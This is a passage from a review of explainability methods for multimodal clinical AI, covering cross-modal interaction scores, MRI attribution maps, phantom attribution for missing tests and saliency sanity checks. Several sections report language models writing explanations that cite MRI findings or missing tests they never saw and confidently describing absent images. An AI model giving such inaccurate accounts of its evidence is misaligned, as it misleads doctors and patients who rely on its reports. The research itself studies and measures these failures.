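If clinical models behave like the average, separate scores for each modality lose little. Most measurements so far suggest that they do. Wenderoth and colleagues used MIMIC-III data, treating 24 hours of vital signs and similar measurements as one modality and five fixed facts, such as age, as the other. Interactions between the modalities made up 1.2% and 6.8% of the behaviour of two kinds of network in predicting a group of diagnosis codes, and 11.0% and 12.3% in predicting death. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training method that explicitly rewards combining the modalities. On MIMIC data, the method raised the share due to interactions from 1.3% to only 2.5%.

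Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, studied 575 patients with a glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their models predicted survival from microscope slides and gene activity, which they joined in four different ways. Interactions made up between 3.0% and 4.8% of the behaviour. Even a network built to multiply the two modalities reached only 3.7%, and the three more accurate networks had no higher shares than the least accurate one. (The formula they print sets half the interaction against full Shapley values that already contain it. If their software followed it, the shares would be roughly twice as high by Wenderoth and colleagues' definition, which is still small.)

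These low figures depend on how a modality is removed and on the scale used for the output. When Swift and colleagues replaced a modality with the average patient's values, interactions in one of the networks made up 3.0%. When they replaced it with zeros, the figure was 12.1%, probably because the zeros were off-manifold. To see the effect of scale, suppose the scan doubles a patient's risk and the note doubles it again, from 1% to 2% to 4%. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add up, so there is no interaction. In percentage points the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, a third of the total increase. Swift and colleagues used the logarithmic scale, which suits their type of model, but doctors usually think in percentages.

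Averages can also hide the patients for whom combining data matters. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to classify blood-forming cells by their RNA and proteins, and interactions between the two made up only 1.9% of its behaviour overall. But for one rare cell type (97 of the 7,132 cells), the interaction accounted for 0.45 of a rise in predicted probability from 0.01 to 0.53. Their overall score averages each interaction over all cases before taking its absolute value, so positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Scoring each patient separately avoids this but is noisier.

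Finally, InterSHAP doesn't measure interactions within a modality. A model that reads "no" and "melena" (black stools from internal bleeding) together may be using an interaction between the two words, but InterSHAP would count it as the note's own effect. Scoring smaller pieces of the data quickly increases the computation needed. Swift and colleagues gave up on scoring patches of the microscope slides because it would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient.

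### Four MRI sequences

Doctors who read a multimodal scan want to know which image mattered and where. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested whether attribution maps can show both. They trained a network to tell low-grade from high-grade gliomas on BraTS scans, with the four sequences (T1, T1 with contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR) stacked into one input. The network classified 88% of patients correctly, and they then applied 16 attribution methods to it.

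To find out which sequences the network relied on, they computed a Shapley value for each sequence, with the network's accuracy on the test set as the payoff and zeros in place of the missing sequences. This requires accuracies for only 16 sets. For each map, they added up the positive scores in each sequence and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by Shapley value, using Kendall's τ. Four sequences form six pairs, and without ties

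$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

so a map that gets five of the six pairs right has a τ of 0.67.

To measure whether a map also finds the right place, they introduced modality-specific feature importance (MSFI). With φ<sub>m</sub> for the importance of sequence *m*, *S<sub>m</sub>* for its positive scores and *L<sub>m</sub>* for the region that should matter,

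$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{1}{\sum_m\phi_m}\sum_m\phi_m\,\frac{\text{sum of }S_m\text{ inside }L_m}{\text{sum of }S_m}$$

If the contrast sequence has an importance of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, and the tumour contains 50% of the contrast map's scores and 90% of the FLAIR map's, the MSFI is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Jin and colleagues present a high MSFI as a sign that a map highlights both the important sequences and the right places in them. But the MSFI can't show whether a map highlights the important sequences, because the formula divides each sequence's scores by their own total. A map with 99% of its colour on a sequence that the network ignores could still get a perfect MSFI, so the ranking test is needed as well.

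On real scans, the region *L* is a doctor's outline of the tumour, so MSFI measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, the researchers needed to know what the network based its predictions on, so they placed artificial tumours in brain images, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The tumour's shape always matched the label in the contrast sequence, matched it 70% of the time in FLAIR, and carried no information in the other two sequences. A new network learned the task with 96% accuracy. The researchers then showed it tumours without the brain, with conflicting shapes in the two informative sequences. Its accuracy was 99% when the contrast sequence had the right shape and 0% when FLAIR did. The network therefore used the contrast sequence alone, and MSFI was the share of that sequence's attribution map that fell inside the tumour.

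The table shows half of the methods. The deletion column gives how much more accuracy falls when the highest-scored parts of real scans are removed first than when parts are removed at random. The last column gives the average plausibility rating by six neurosurgeons, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Ranking of sequences (τ) | MSFI, artificial tumours | Deletion | Neurosurgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
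| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Feature ablation | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

Most methods ranked the sequences fairly well, although results varied a lot between patients. No method reliably found the features within the sequences. Even the best one placed about half of its scores outside the tumour, and most did far worse.

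The MSFI test is a little too strict. The two classes differed in the tumour's shape, which is as visible in the pixels just outside the edge as in those just inside, so a perfectly faithful map could place a good part of its scores outside the outline. That might explain guided backpropagation's score of 0.49, but hardly a score of 0.03. Guided backpropagation's lead is also less impressive than it looks. Arends and colleagues found that its ECG maps partly persist after every weight in the network is randomised, so it may be good at tracing edges regardless of how the network uses them.

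The neurosurgeons gave their highest average rating to SmoothGrad, which had placed almost no attribution inside the artificial tumours. They rated maps of real scans from only two patients and hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). One said he would spend 90% of his time on the contrast sequence, and he marked down a map that showed the tumour well in FLAIR because he wanted the contrast sequence highlighted. His preference is sensible for reading a scan but not for judging the map, because the network might have relied on FLAIR.

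*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a longer study by the same group, suggests that the good result on sequences is less general than it seemed. With five networks trained from different starting weights, the average τ for gliomas ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. On a second task, finding meniscus tears in knee MRI scans taken from three directions, the average τ ranged from −0.52 for the plain gradient to 0.35 for LIME and Shapley sampling, so several methods tended to rank the three views in the wrong order. Removing the highest-scored parts of the knee scans did no more damage than removing random parts. Methods that did well on one task did not tend to do well on the other.

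Part of the disagreement may come from the reference ranking. It describes the network's accuracy over all patients, whereas each map explains one prediction, and the network may have relied on different sequences for different patients. The scans with blanked-out sequences were also unlike anything in the training data. These problems would lower τ even for a perfect map, but they can't explain the results on the artificial tumours, where the network ignored all but one sequence.

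The 30 neurosurgeons in the longer study agreed more, but their agreement of 0.53 was still below the usual minimum of 0.67. A later section covers whether such maps help doctors catch wrong predictions.

### Why Grad-CAM gives one map for all four

Grad-CAM has no τ in the table because it produces the same map for every sequence. The network's first layer adds the sequences together. At each position, a filter computes something like

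$$h=w_1x_{\text{T1}}+w_2x_{\text{contrast}}+w_3x_{\text{T2}}+w_4x_{\text{FLAIR}}$$

and all later layers see only *h*. If the weights are equal, a bright spot of 2 in the contrast sequence and nothing in FLAIR gives the same *h* as nothing in the contrast sequence and 2 in FLAIR. Grad-CAM reads its scores from the last convolutional layer, where a position in the brain still exists but the sequences no longer do. Gradients can separate the sequences because they continue back through the first layer to the separate inputs.

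KernelSHAP and feature permutation also gave a single map for all four sequences. For KernelSHAP the reason was practical, because the software accepted only one division of the image into patches and so covered the same patch in every sequence at once. Grad-CAM's problem comes from the network's design. With intermediate fusion, Grad-CAM can produce a map for each sequence's branch before the branches join, but a score of 0.8 in one branch doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.8 in another.

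### Pixels, words and laboratory values

A scan, a note and a potassium level have no natural unit in common, whereas MRI sequences share a grid. Researchers also often score these different kinds of data with different methods. Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, predicted death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-III records. They scored vital signs and laboratory values with Integrated Gradients, and words with methods based on the language model's attention. In such a system, a word's score of 0.3 can't be ranked against a heart rate's score of 0.2, because the two scores measure different things.

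Using one attribution method for every modality makes the scores only partly comparable. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs a baseline for each modality, perhaps a healthy scan, a blank note and an average potassium level. Replacing a note with a blank one removes all its content, while replacing a potassium level with the average changes one value slightly. The note may therefore score higher simply because it is further from its baseline.

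The number of pieces matters as well. Take the product model *ab* again, and let the software score the scan as 49 patches and the note as one piece. The scan's share of the Shapley values now depends on how *a* is computed from the patches:

| How the software scores the scan | Scan's share | Note's share |
|---|---|---|
| As one piece | 50% | 50% |
| As 49 patches, when *a* = 1 requires all of them | 98% | 2% |
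| As 49 patches, when any one of them makes *a* = 1 | 2% | 98% |

If the model needs every patch, the output rises only when the last of the 50 pieces enters, and 49 of those pieces belong to the scan. If any patch is enough, the note completes the combination unless it enters first, which happens in one of every 50 orders. In all three rows, the model gives the same outputs for the same patient when the scan and the note are each either wholly present or wholly absent. Real scans lie somewhere between the two extremes, but a statement that "the image contributed 70%" means little without a description of how the inputs were divided into pieces.

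Adding up absolute values creates another distortion. Suppose a scan's 48 patches have scores that alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, and one word has a score of 0.5. The patches' scores sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 0.48, so the scan would appear to contribute almost half. MM-SHAP, a popular measure, adds up absolute Shapley values, and Amit and colleagues criticise it for discarding the direction of each effect. Sampling noise makes the distortion worse, because more pieces add more noise to the sum.

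It seems safer to score whole modalities first and then divide each one's share among its parts. The scan's share would then stay at 50%, however many patches the scan was divided into. Someone would still have to decide whether to count four MRI sequences as one modality or four.

Ravichandran and colleagues' deletion test shows how easily such choices affect a conclusion. They replaced the highest-scored words, or the highest-scored time points of the vital signs and laboratory values, and measured the AUROC:

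| What they replaced | Highest-scored | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.032 |
| 15 words | 0.734 | 0.799 | 0.065 |
| 5 time points | 0.664 | 0.726 | 0.062 |
| 15 time points | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.047 |

Both kinds of scores beat random choice, so they contain some information about the models. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that the measurements over time matter more than the text, because replacing time points lowers the AUROC much further than replacing words. But replacing random time points causes most of that drop too. Fifteen time points make up a much larger share of a 48-hour record than fifteen words do of a long set of notes. The table's word results also come from a text-only model, while its time-point results come from a multimodal one. The models' overall performance is better evidence that text adds little. The measurements alone gave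 an AUROC of 0.80, and adding nursing notes raised it to 0.83 at best.

A final-year medical student also marked the important passages in the notes of 200 patients. The marked passages overlapped very little with the highest-scored words (F1, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.08 and 0.17). Where a note contained "no melena", the student marked both words, but only "melena" scored highly. The model may have missed the negation, or used it in a way that single-word scores can't show. Rerunning the model without "no" would distinguish these two possibilities.

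### A scan that the model ignores

A multimodal model can learn to rely on one modality and neglect the rest, which researchers call modality collapse. The usual sign is that a model with only one modality does about as well as the model with all of them. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical report. One attribution map highlights hazy areas of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough" in the report. Both look plausible, so a doctor would assume the model had found the disease on the X-ray, even if it had used only the report.

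An exact method wouldn't make this mistake if the output did not depend on the X-ray at all, because every pixel would then have a gradient of zero. The danger is a model that uses the X-ray very slightly, say

$$f=0.99\,b+0.01\,a$$

where *a* again stands for the image and *b* for the text. The image's scores add up to only 0.01, but software that draws the two maps separately usually scales the colours of each to its own maximum. The lung then glows as brightly as the word. A common colour scale, or simply the two totals printed beside the maps, would expose the problem.

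Agarwal would also measure how removing one modality changes the scores of another. In the scan and note example at the beginning of this section, this distinguishes the two models, because removing the note lowers the scan's score from 0.5 to 0 in the product model but leaves it at 0.5 in the average. The method requires choosing how to represent a missing modality in the model's input, which causes further problems when a patient never had the test.

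Collapse can take a stranger form in vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in words. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 such models written summaries of people's clinical data and asked whether each person had depression (in a German study of 1,772 people) or cognitive decline (in an American study of 1,336). They then added a passage stating that an MRI scan was available, without supplying one. In later conditions they supplied the scan or an unrelated picture, such as a photograph of a dog. The table gives the F1 scores of the two small models whose scores changed most on the depression task.

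| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| With a mention of MRI, no scan | 0.728 | 0.480 |
| With a false mention of functional MRI, no scan | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| With a remark about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

Adding the actual scan and measured brain-region volumes gave Qwen a score of 0.723, no better than the mention alone. Across the 12 models, replacing the scan with an unrelated picture did not consistently worsen predictions.

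Much of the rise in F1 from 0.153 to 0.728 probably comes from a lower threshold for answering "depressed" rather than better diagnosis. With clinical data only, the model rarely gave that answer. Mentioning MRI raised the probability of depression it assigned to both patients and healthy participants. Answering "depressed" for everybody would give an F1 of 0.57, because about 40% of the participants were depressed. The remaining difference suggests that the model could already extract some useful information from the clinical data, but its threshold had been too high. Larger models' scores changed little, and on the cognitive-decline task, several models did worse when MRI was mentioned.

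Vu and Balloccu's results show a problem that attribution maps would have to handle, although they did not compute any. If a model responds to the presence of a scan rather than its content, the scan's attribution score depends on the comparison. The score is high when the scan is compared with no scan, and close to zero when it is compared with another person's. The second comparison is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the model's output depends on anything in this patient's brain scan. In the condition without a scan, the credit belongs to the word "MRI" in the instructions, which is the same for every patient.

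The models' written explanations did not reliably show what influenced their answers. Larger models began to cite MRI findings when they received the scan, even where their accuracy did not change. A clinical psychologist rated 48 explanations from Qwen, half of them written with the scan. Those written with the scan scored higher for faithfulness (about 2.8 out of 4, compared with 2.1) but still contained clinical details that nobody could verify. Vu and Balloccu then trained Qwen to prefer answers that did not refer to MRI. It stopped mentioning brain findings, and its F1 when MRI was mentioned fell from 0.728 to 0.496. They could not determine whether the training had stopped the model from relying on the mention or only from writing about it.

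## What does an explanation say about a test the patient never had?

A model that predicts dementia from brain scans, spinal fluid and memory tests must often make predictions for patients who have had only the memory tests. Amyloid PET, a scan that measures deposits of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, is expensive, and many people decline the lumbar puncture needed to collect spinal fluid. Most models still need a value for each missing result, so the software fills one in, often the average of the training patients. An attribution method then scores the filled-in value the same way it scores a measured one.

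Suppose a model adds 0.02 to its risk score for every unit of amyloid, and the reference value is 10. A patient has never had the scan, so the software fills in the mean, 40. The attribution for amyloid is

$$0.02\times(40-10)=0.6$$

If the patient's memory scores have an attribution of 1.4 out of a total of 2.0, the remaining 30% belongs to an amyloid test that nobody performed. The doctor would see a bar labelled "amyloid" pointing towards dementia.

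Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. With *M* for the set of missing modalities and φ<sub>k</sub> for the Shapley value of modality *k*, the phantom share is

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}$$

### Five ways to handle the gap

To measure this share, Kamalov used complete data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research cohort. The network had to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, and 91 of them did. For each person, Kamalov hid each of the 15 possible combinations of the four costly modalities (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and the APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's) and always left the memory tests and demographic data visible. Because the hidden results existed,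 Kamalov could also restore them and see how much the prediction changed.

The table compares five strategies for missing data. It gives the phantom share for two references: an input with every modality set to its average, and a sample of real training patients.

| Strategy | What the network receives for a missing test | AUROC | Phantom share, average input | Phantom share, training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
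| Mean imputation | The training average | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | Twenty values predicted from the patient's other data, one at a time | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Indicator | The training average and a flag for "missing" | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Placeholder | A learned code for "missing" | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The strategies predict about equally well, so accuracy doesn't show how large the phantom share is. With training patients as the reference, which Kamalov recommends, the share ranges from 12% to 23%. It rises from 5–10% with one modality missing to 28–45% with all four missing. If attribution were split equally among the six modalities, four missing ones would get 67%, so the network does rely more on the data it has. But under multiple imputation, a missing amyloid scan alone got 21%, more than the 17% it would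 get from an equal split.

Mean imputation gets 0% only because the filled-in value and the reference are the same number, which leaves no difference to score. The same thing happened with the swallowing test, whose baseline showed the disease itself. In the example above, with a reference of 40, amyloid's attribution would be 0.02 × (40 − 40) = 0. The scan could still matter, because a real result of 90 would raise the risk score by 1.0.

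The same strategy has a phantom share of 17.8% when real patients are the reference. A threshold in the network can cause this. Suppose half the training patients have an amyloid level of 5 and the other half 75, and the network adds 0.4 to the risk above a level of 30. Each missing value is replaced with the mean, 40, which is far from any training patient's level but above the threshold, so the network adds 0.4 for everyone without a scan. The average addition over the training patients is 0.2, so the missing scan is assigned the difference, 0.2.

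Multiple imputation has the highest phantom share, probably because its invented values are more specific. If a patient's memory is poor, the software may predict an amyloid level of 80, which gets an attribution of 0.02 × (80 − 10) = 1.4. The phantom share is then 50%, although the software inferred the amyloid level entirely from the patient's other tests. Imputation may well improve the prediction, but the explanation wrongly credits the amyloid test for information that came from the other tests.

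One could leave missing modalities out of the Shapley calculation. The 0.6 in the first example would then become part of the starting value, and the memory scores would get all the remaining credit. The doctor would still need to know that the starting value is based on an assumed amyloid level of 40.

Filling in missing values also distorts attributions averaged over many patients. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, study hospital networks where each site fails to record a different block of variables. In their simplest simulation, the squared bias was 0.111 when they filled the gaps with averages and 0.112 when they used predicted values. They conclude that switching between standard imputation methods does not remove the bias. But the simulated variables were independent of one another, so the recorded values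 carried no information about the missing ones, and prediction was bound to do about as badly as averaging.

Their own method starts from the patients with complete data. It learns how each patient's effect on the scores depends on the variables that an incomplete site recorded, then uses that site's patients to correct the estimate. This reduced the squared bias to 0.003. In Alzheimer's data, imputation could make the scores less accurate than using the 300 complete patients alone. The scores describe a population, so the method can't correct the explanation for one patient.

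### When the absence means something

Doctors order tests for reasons, so a missing test can carry information. According to *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, doctors in the MIMIC-III intensive-care records ordered more tests for patients who later died, perhaps because they watched sicker patients more closely. A model may therefore be right to lower its risk estimate when nobody ordered a test, and a faithful explanation should attribute part of the lower estimate to the missing test. The same records show fewer test orders for women, Black patients and publicly insured patients. Medical differences between the groups may explain this, but if the cause is unequal care, a model could still learn that fewer tests mean less illness.

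Imputation doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of testing from the model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that its prediction model can still partly detect which tests a patient had after another network has filled in the missing values. With mean imputation, for example, a network can learn to recognise a value of exactly 40.0 that recurs in hundreds of records.

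The missing scan can therefore earn credit in two ways. Suppose the model also subtracts 0.3 from the risk score whenever the amyloid scan is missing, and the reference patient has had the scan. For the patient with a filled-in value of 40, the attributions are:

- 0.6 for the invented amyloid value;
- −0.3 for the fact that nobody did the scan;
- 1.4 for the memory scores.

The −0.3 reflects a fact about this patient's record, while the 0.6 rests on a value the software filled in. If the software scores the scan as a single modality, the two combine to 0.3 and the phantom share is 0.3/1.7, or 18%. If it scores them separately, their absolute values add up to 0.9 and the share is 0.9/2.3, or 39%. Kamalov's indicator strategy, which had the lowest phantom share, also scores the filled-in value and the flag together. Part of its advantage could come from this cancellation, and the published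 figures can't rule that out.

Kamalov concedes that the measure mixes the two kinds of credit, but suggests that the credit under the placeholder and dropout strategies reflects real information, because people in this cohort did not miss scans at random. This is doubtful for these networks. Kamalov trained them on people who had every test and hid modalities at random, so a missing scan was unrelated to anyone's health during training. More likely, the networks learned to infer what the scan would have shown from the other modalities, much as multiple imputation does explicitly.

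Permutation methods, which shuffle one variable between patients, mix the two kinds of credit in another way. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that ignores missing values instead of filling them in. To score a variable's importance, the researchers shuffled its measured values together with its markers for "missing". They point out that the scores therefore reflect both the variable's value and whether anyone measured it.

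About 70% of the records used to test the uncertainty estimates had no spinal-fluid results. If 70% of patients lack a result, random shuffling replaces one measured value with another for only 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3). For 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), it turns a measured value into a missing one or the reverse. The other 49% have no result before or after. A high importance score could therefore come almost entirely from which patients were tested. Shuffling values only among patients who had the test would isolate the effect of the value, and removing those patients' results would show the effect of losing a result.

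### How a model fails without a modality

An attribution score doesn't show how much worse the predictions get without a test, or whether anyone would notice. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, propose a framework that measures both. Their example is a network that estimates the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, from an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart) and an ECG. A value of 40% or less indicates a common type of heart failure. The value of modality *m* is the rise in the average error when it is missing:

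$$\Delta_m=\text{error without }m-\text{error with all modalities}$$

An error is critical if the prediction and the patient's true value fall on opposite sides of 40%. A critical error caused by the missing modality is loud when the prediction is close to 40%, where a careful doctor would want a second look, and silent when the prediction is far from 40%. For a patient whose true value is 30%, a prediction of 42% would be a loud error and a prediction of 60% would be a silent one.

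On 245 real test cases, the average error was 10.3 percentage points with both modalities, 18.6 without the echocardiogram and 15.1 without the ECG. The AUROC for detecting values of 40% or less fell from 0.766 to 0.693 without the echocardiogram and to 0.750 without the ECG. Losing the ECG raised the error by almost half but hardly changed how well the network ranked patients. This is probably because Bui and colleagues trained the network on complete data and then replaced the missing modality with zeros. Zeros that were not in the training data can shift all predictions up or down, so some of the added error may come from the zeros rather than from the loss of the ECG's information.

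They have so far counted loud and silent failures only on artificial data, in which they made the echocardiogram much more informative than the ECG. Its Δ was 5.5, compared with 1.8 for the ECG, but the share of silent failures was about the same (31% and 32%). A modality's importance therefore did not predict how visible the errors would be without it.

Filling in an entire modality can harm the prediction as well as the explanation. Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six multimodal networks on nine physiological datasets in *MuteBench*. On seven of the nine datasets, losing whole channels or modalities lowered the AUROC more than losing stretches of a signal. In an ECG experiment, filling the gaps with a generative model improved diagnosis when parts of a lead were missing but worsened it when whole leads were missing.

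Some designs don't fill in missing data. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) switches off every path through the network that involves the missing modality and gives the other paths more weight, so there is no invented value to score. This doesn't guarantee a phantom share of zero, since Kamalov's dropout strategy also removed the missing modality and still had a phantom share of 13%.

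Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues instead make the model less confident when an important modality is missing. They multiply its uncertainty by

$$1+\beta\sum_{k\in M} I_k$$

where *I<sub>k</sub>* is the modality's share of the total importance and β sets the strength of the adjustment. With their β of 0.4, losing a modality with a quarter of the importance raises the uncertainty by 10%. The model then withholds its most uncertain predictions. The adjustment raised the accuracy of the remaining predictions from 89.3% to 90.0%, but it also withheld slightly more of them, and the researchers chose β on the same records. The gain is too small to establish that the adjustment works. It does at least treat a missing test as a reason for doubt instead of as evidence about the patient.

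### When a language model writes the explanation

Hospitals may prefer a paragraph to a bar chart, and several recent systems pass the attribution scores to a language model that writes one. In the second half of the study, Kamalov tested four such writers: three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They described the predictions for 40 people, each with 16 combinations of missing tests (including none), five missing-data strategies and four kinds of instruction, which makes 51,200 reports. The instructions were:

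1. **Free:** the model gets the scores and a list of the tests the patient had, but no statement that others are missing.
2. **Explicit:** the prompt also names the missing tests and asks the model to mention them.
3. **Template:** the model fills in fixed fields, including one for missing tests and one for the expected effect of getting each.
4. **Verified:** software checks the claims in the completed template and returns any errors for correction, up to three times.

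In each cell, the first figure is for the three Qwen models together and the second for Claude.

| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged | Claims citing a missing test as evidence | Correct claims about getting a missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 48%, 90% | 2.1%, 1.0% | 39%, 17% |
| Explicit | 88%, 88% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 27%, 6% |
| Template | 85%, 95% | 0.2%, 0.1% | 41%, 82% |
| Verified | 84%, 95% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 69%, 99.9% |

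Naming the missing tests in the prompt fixed most of the Qwen models' omissions and nearly all of the false evidence. The 2.1% is a share of claims, and each report contains many claims. Another language model read a sample of the free Qwen reports and found that 17.5% of them cited a missing test as evidence. In one report from a smaller sample, the model treated missing MRI, PET, spinal-fluid and gene results as reassuring negative findings.

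Language models can also invent such evidence without any attribution scores. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models current at the start of 2026 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. Its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

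Qwen wrongly reported a test as missing in 3% of its reports on people with complete data. This happened most often with the explicit prompt, which told the model to name what was missing, and never with the template, which let it write "none".

Kamalov also reports that the odds of a report citing a missing test as evidence double when the phantom share of the attribution scores rises from 0 to 100%. The best and worst strategies differ in phantom share by 11 percentage points, which by the same formula raises the odds by only about 8%. Each additional missing test multiplies the odds by 2.4. Choosing a strategy with a lower phantom share would therefore improve the written report much less than naming the missing tests in the prompt.

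### Would the missing test change anything?

The table's last column matters most to a doctor deciding whether to order a scan. Kamalov counted a test as changing the assessment if restoring its result moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points. Depending on the strategy, the amyloid scan did so in 26% to 43% of cases, and the gene test in 3% to 10%.

Attribution scores don't show whether a test the patient never had would have mattered. Some reports argued that an amyloid scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but the score measured the contribution of the value filled in for the missing result.

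The Qwen models predicted in 71% of their statements that a missing test would change the assessment, but it did so in 26%. Kamalov concludes that Claude made the opposite error, because it predicted no change in 76% of its statements, and compares this with a study of models predicting their own behaviour. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten vision-language models incomplete inputs for non-medical tasks, asked whether the missing part would change their answer, and then supplied it. In 78 of 80 settings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. When the models named a film's genres from its plot or its poster alone, adding the other typically changed 70% of the answers, while the models had predicted a change in about 10%.

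Kamalov's counts don't support the comparison. Restoring the test changed the assessment in only 17% of the cases Claude commented on, so "no change" was usually correct. The published rates work out to about 456 cases in which Claude wrongly predicted a change and about 91 in which it wrongly ruled one out. Both kinds of writer therefore mostly overstated the value of further tests, which could lead to unnecessary scans and lumbar punctures.

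Because the rate of real changes was low, always predicting no change would have been right for 74% of all the Qwen models' statements, slightly more often than the Qwen models were after verification. Claude's 99.9% is much better, but it mainly shows that Claude can copy a correction, because the software returned each wrong claim with the reason it was wrong.

Verification did little to reduce errors in claims about tests the patient had taken. In a sample of the Qwen reports, 12% to 14% of the statements about whether something raised or lowered the risk contradicted the scores, with or without verification. The checking software had overlooked nearly all such statements, finding 120 where a language model reading the same reports found 8,615. Claude made almost no such errors, but the models that judged it came from the same company.

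Checking claims about missing tests has a more basic limit. The check relied on restoring hidden results, but a patient who has never had the scan has no result to restore. Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical results or leaving advice about missing tests out of the report. In the first example, the attributions total 1.4 if the amyloid level is 10, 2.0 at the filled-in level of 40, and 3.0 at 90. From these three totals, a doctor can see how much the scan could change the prediction and that the current prediction assumes an average result.

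## How can faithfulness be tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Nobody can check an attribution map the way Kamalov could check a claim about a missing amyloid scan, by restoring the real result. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test for something that should follow if a map is faithful. They damage the model and see whether the map changes, remove the highest-scored inputs and see whether the prediction changes, or build a task whose answer they know. With some of these tests, researchers can still accept an unfaithful map or reject a faithful one.

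### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation checks. The weight check replaces the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output backwards, and the map should stop resembling the original. Arends and colleagues later applied this check to ECGs.

For the label check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a CT scan's map stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

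Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that has no connection with the network. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. When the signs were ignored, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies by the pixel values and the image therefore remains visible whatever the network does. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

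Passing the weight check shows that a map depends on the weights, but useless maps can pass too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, looked at SSIM, a common measure of similarity for this check. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two maps, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and this may be part of the reason why the plain gradient passes so easily.

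A faithful method can also fail a weight-randomization test, where a map that changes little counts as a failure. Suppose the early layers of a chest X-ray network don't respond to the black border of the image. Randomizing the later layers can't make the output depend on the border, so a faithful map gives the border low scores before and after, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients when they replaced high-scored regions with blurred copies.

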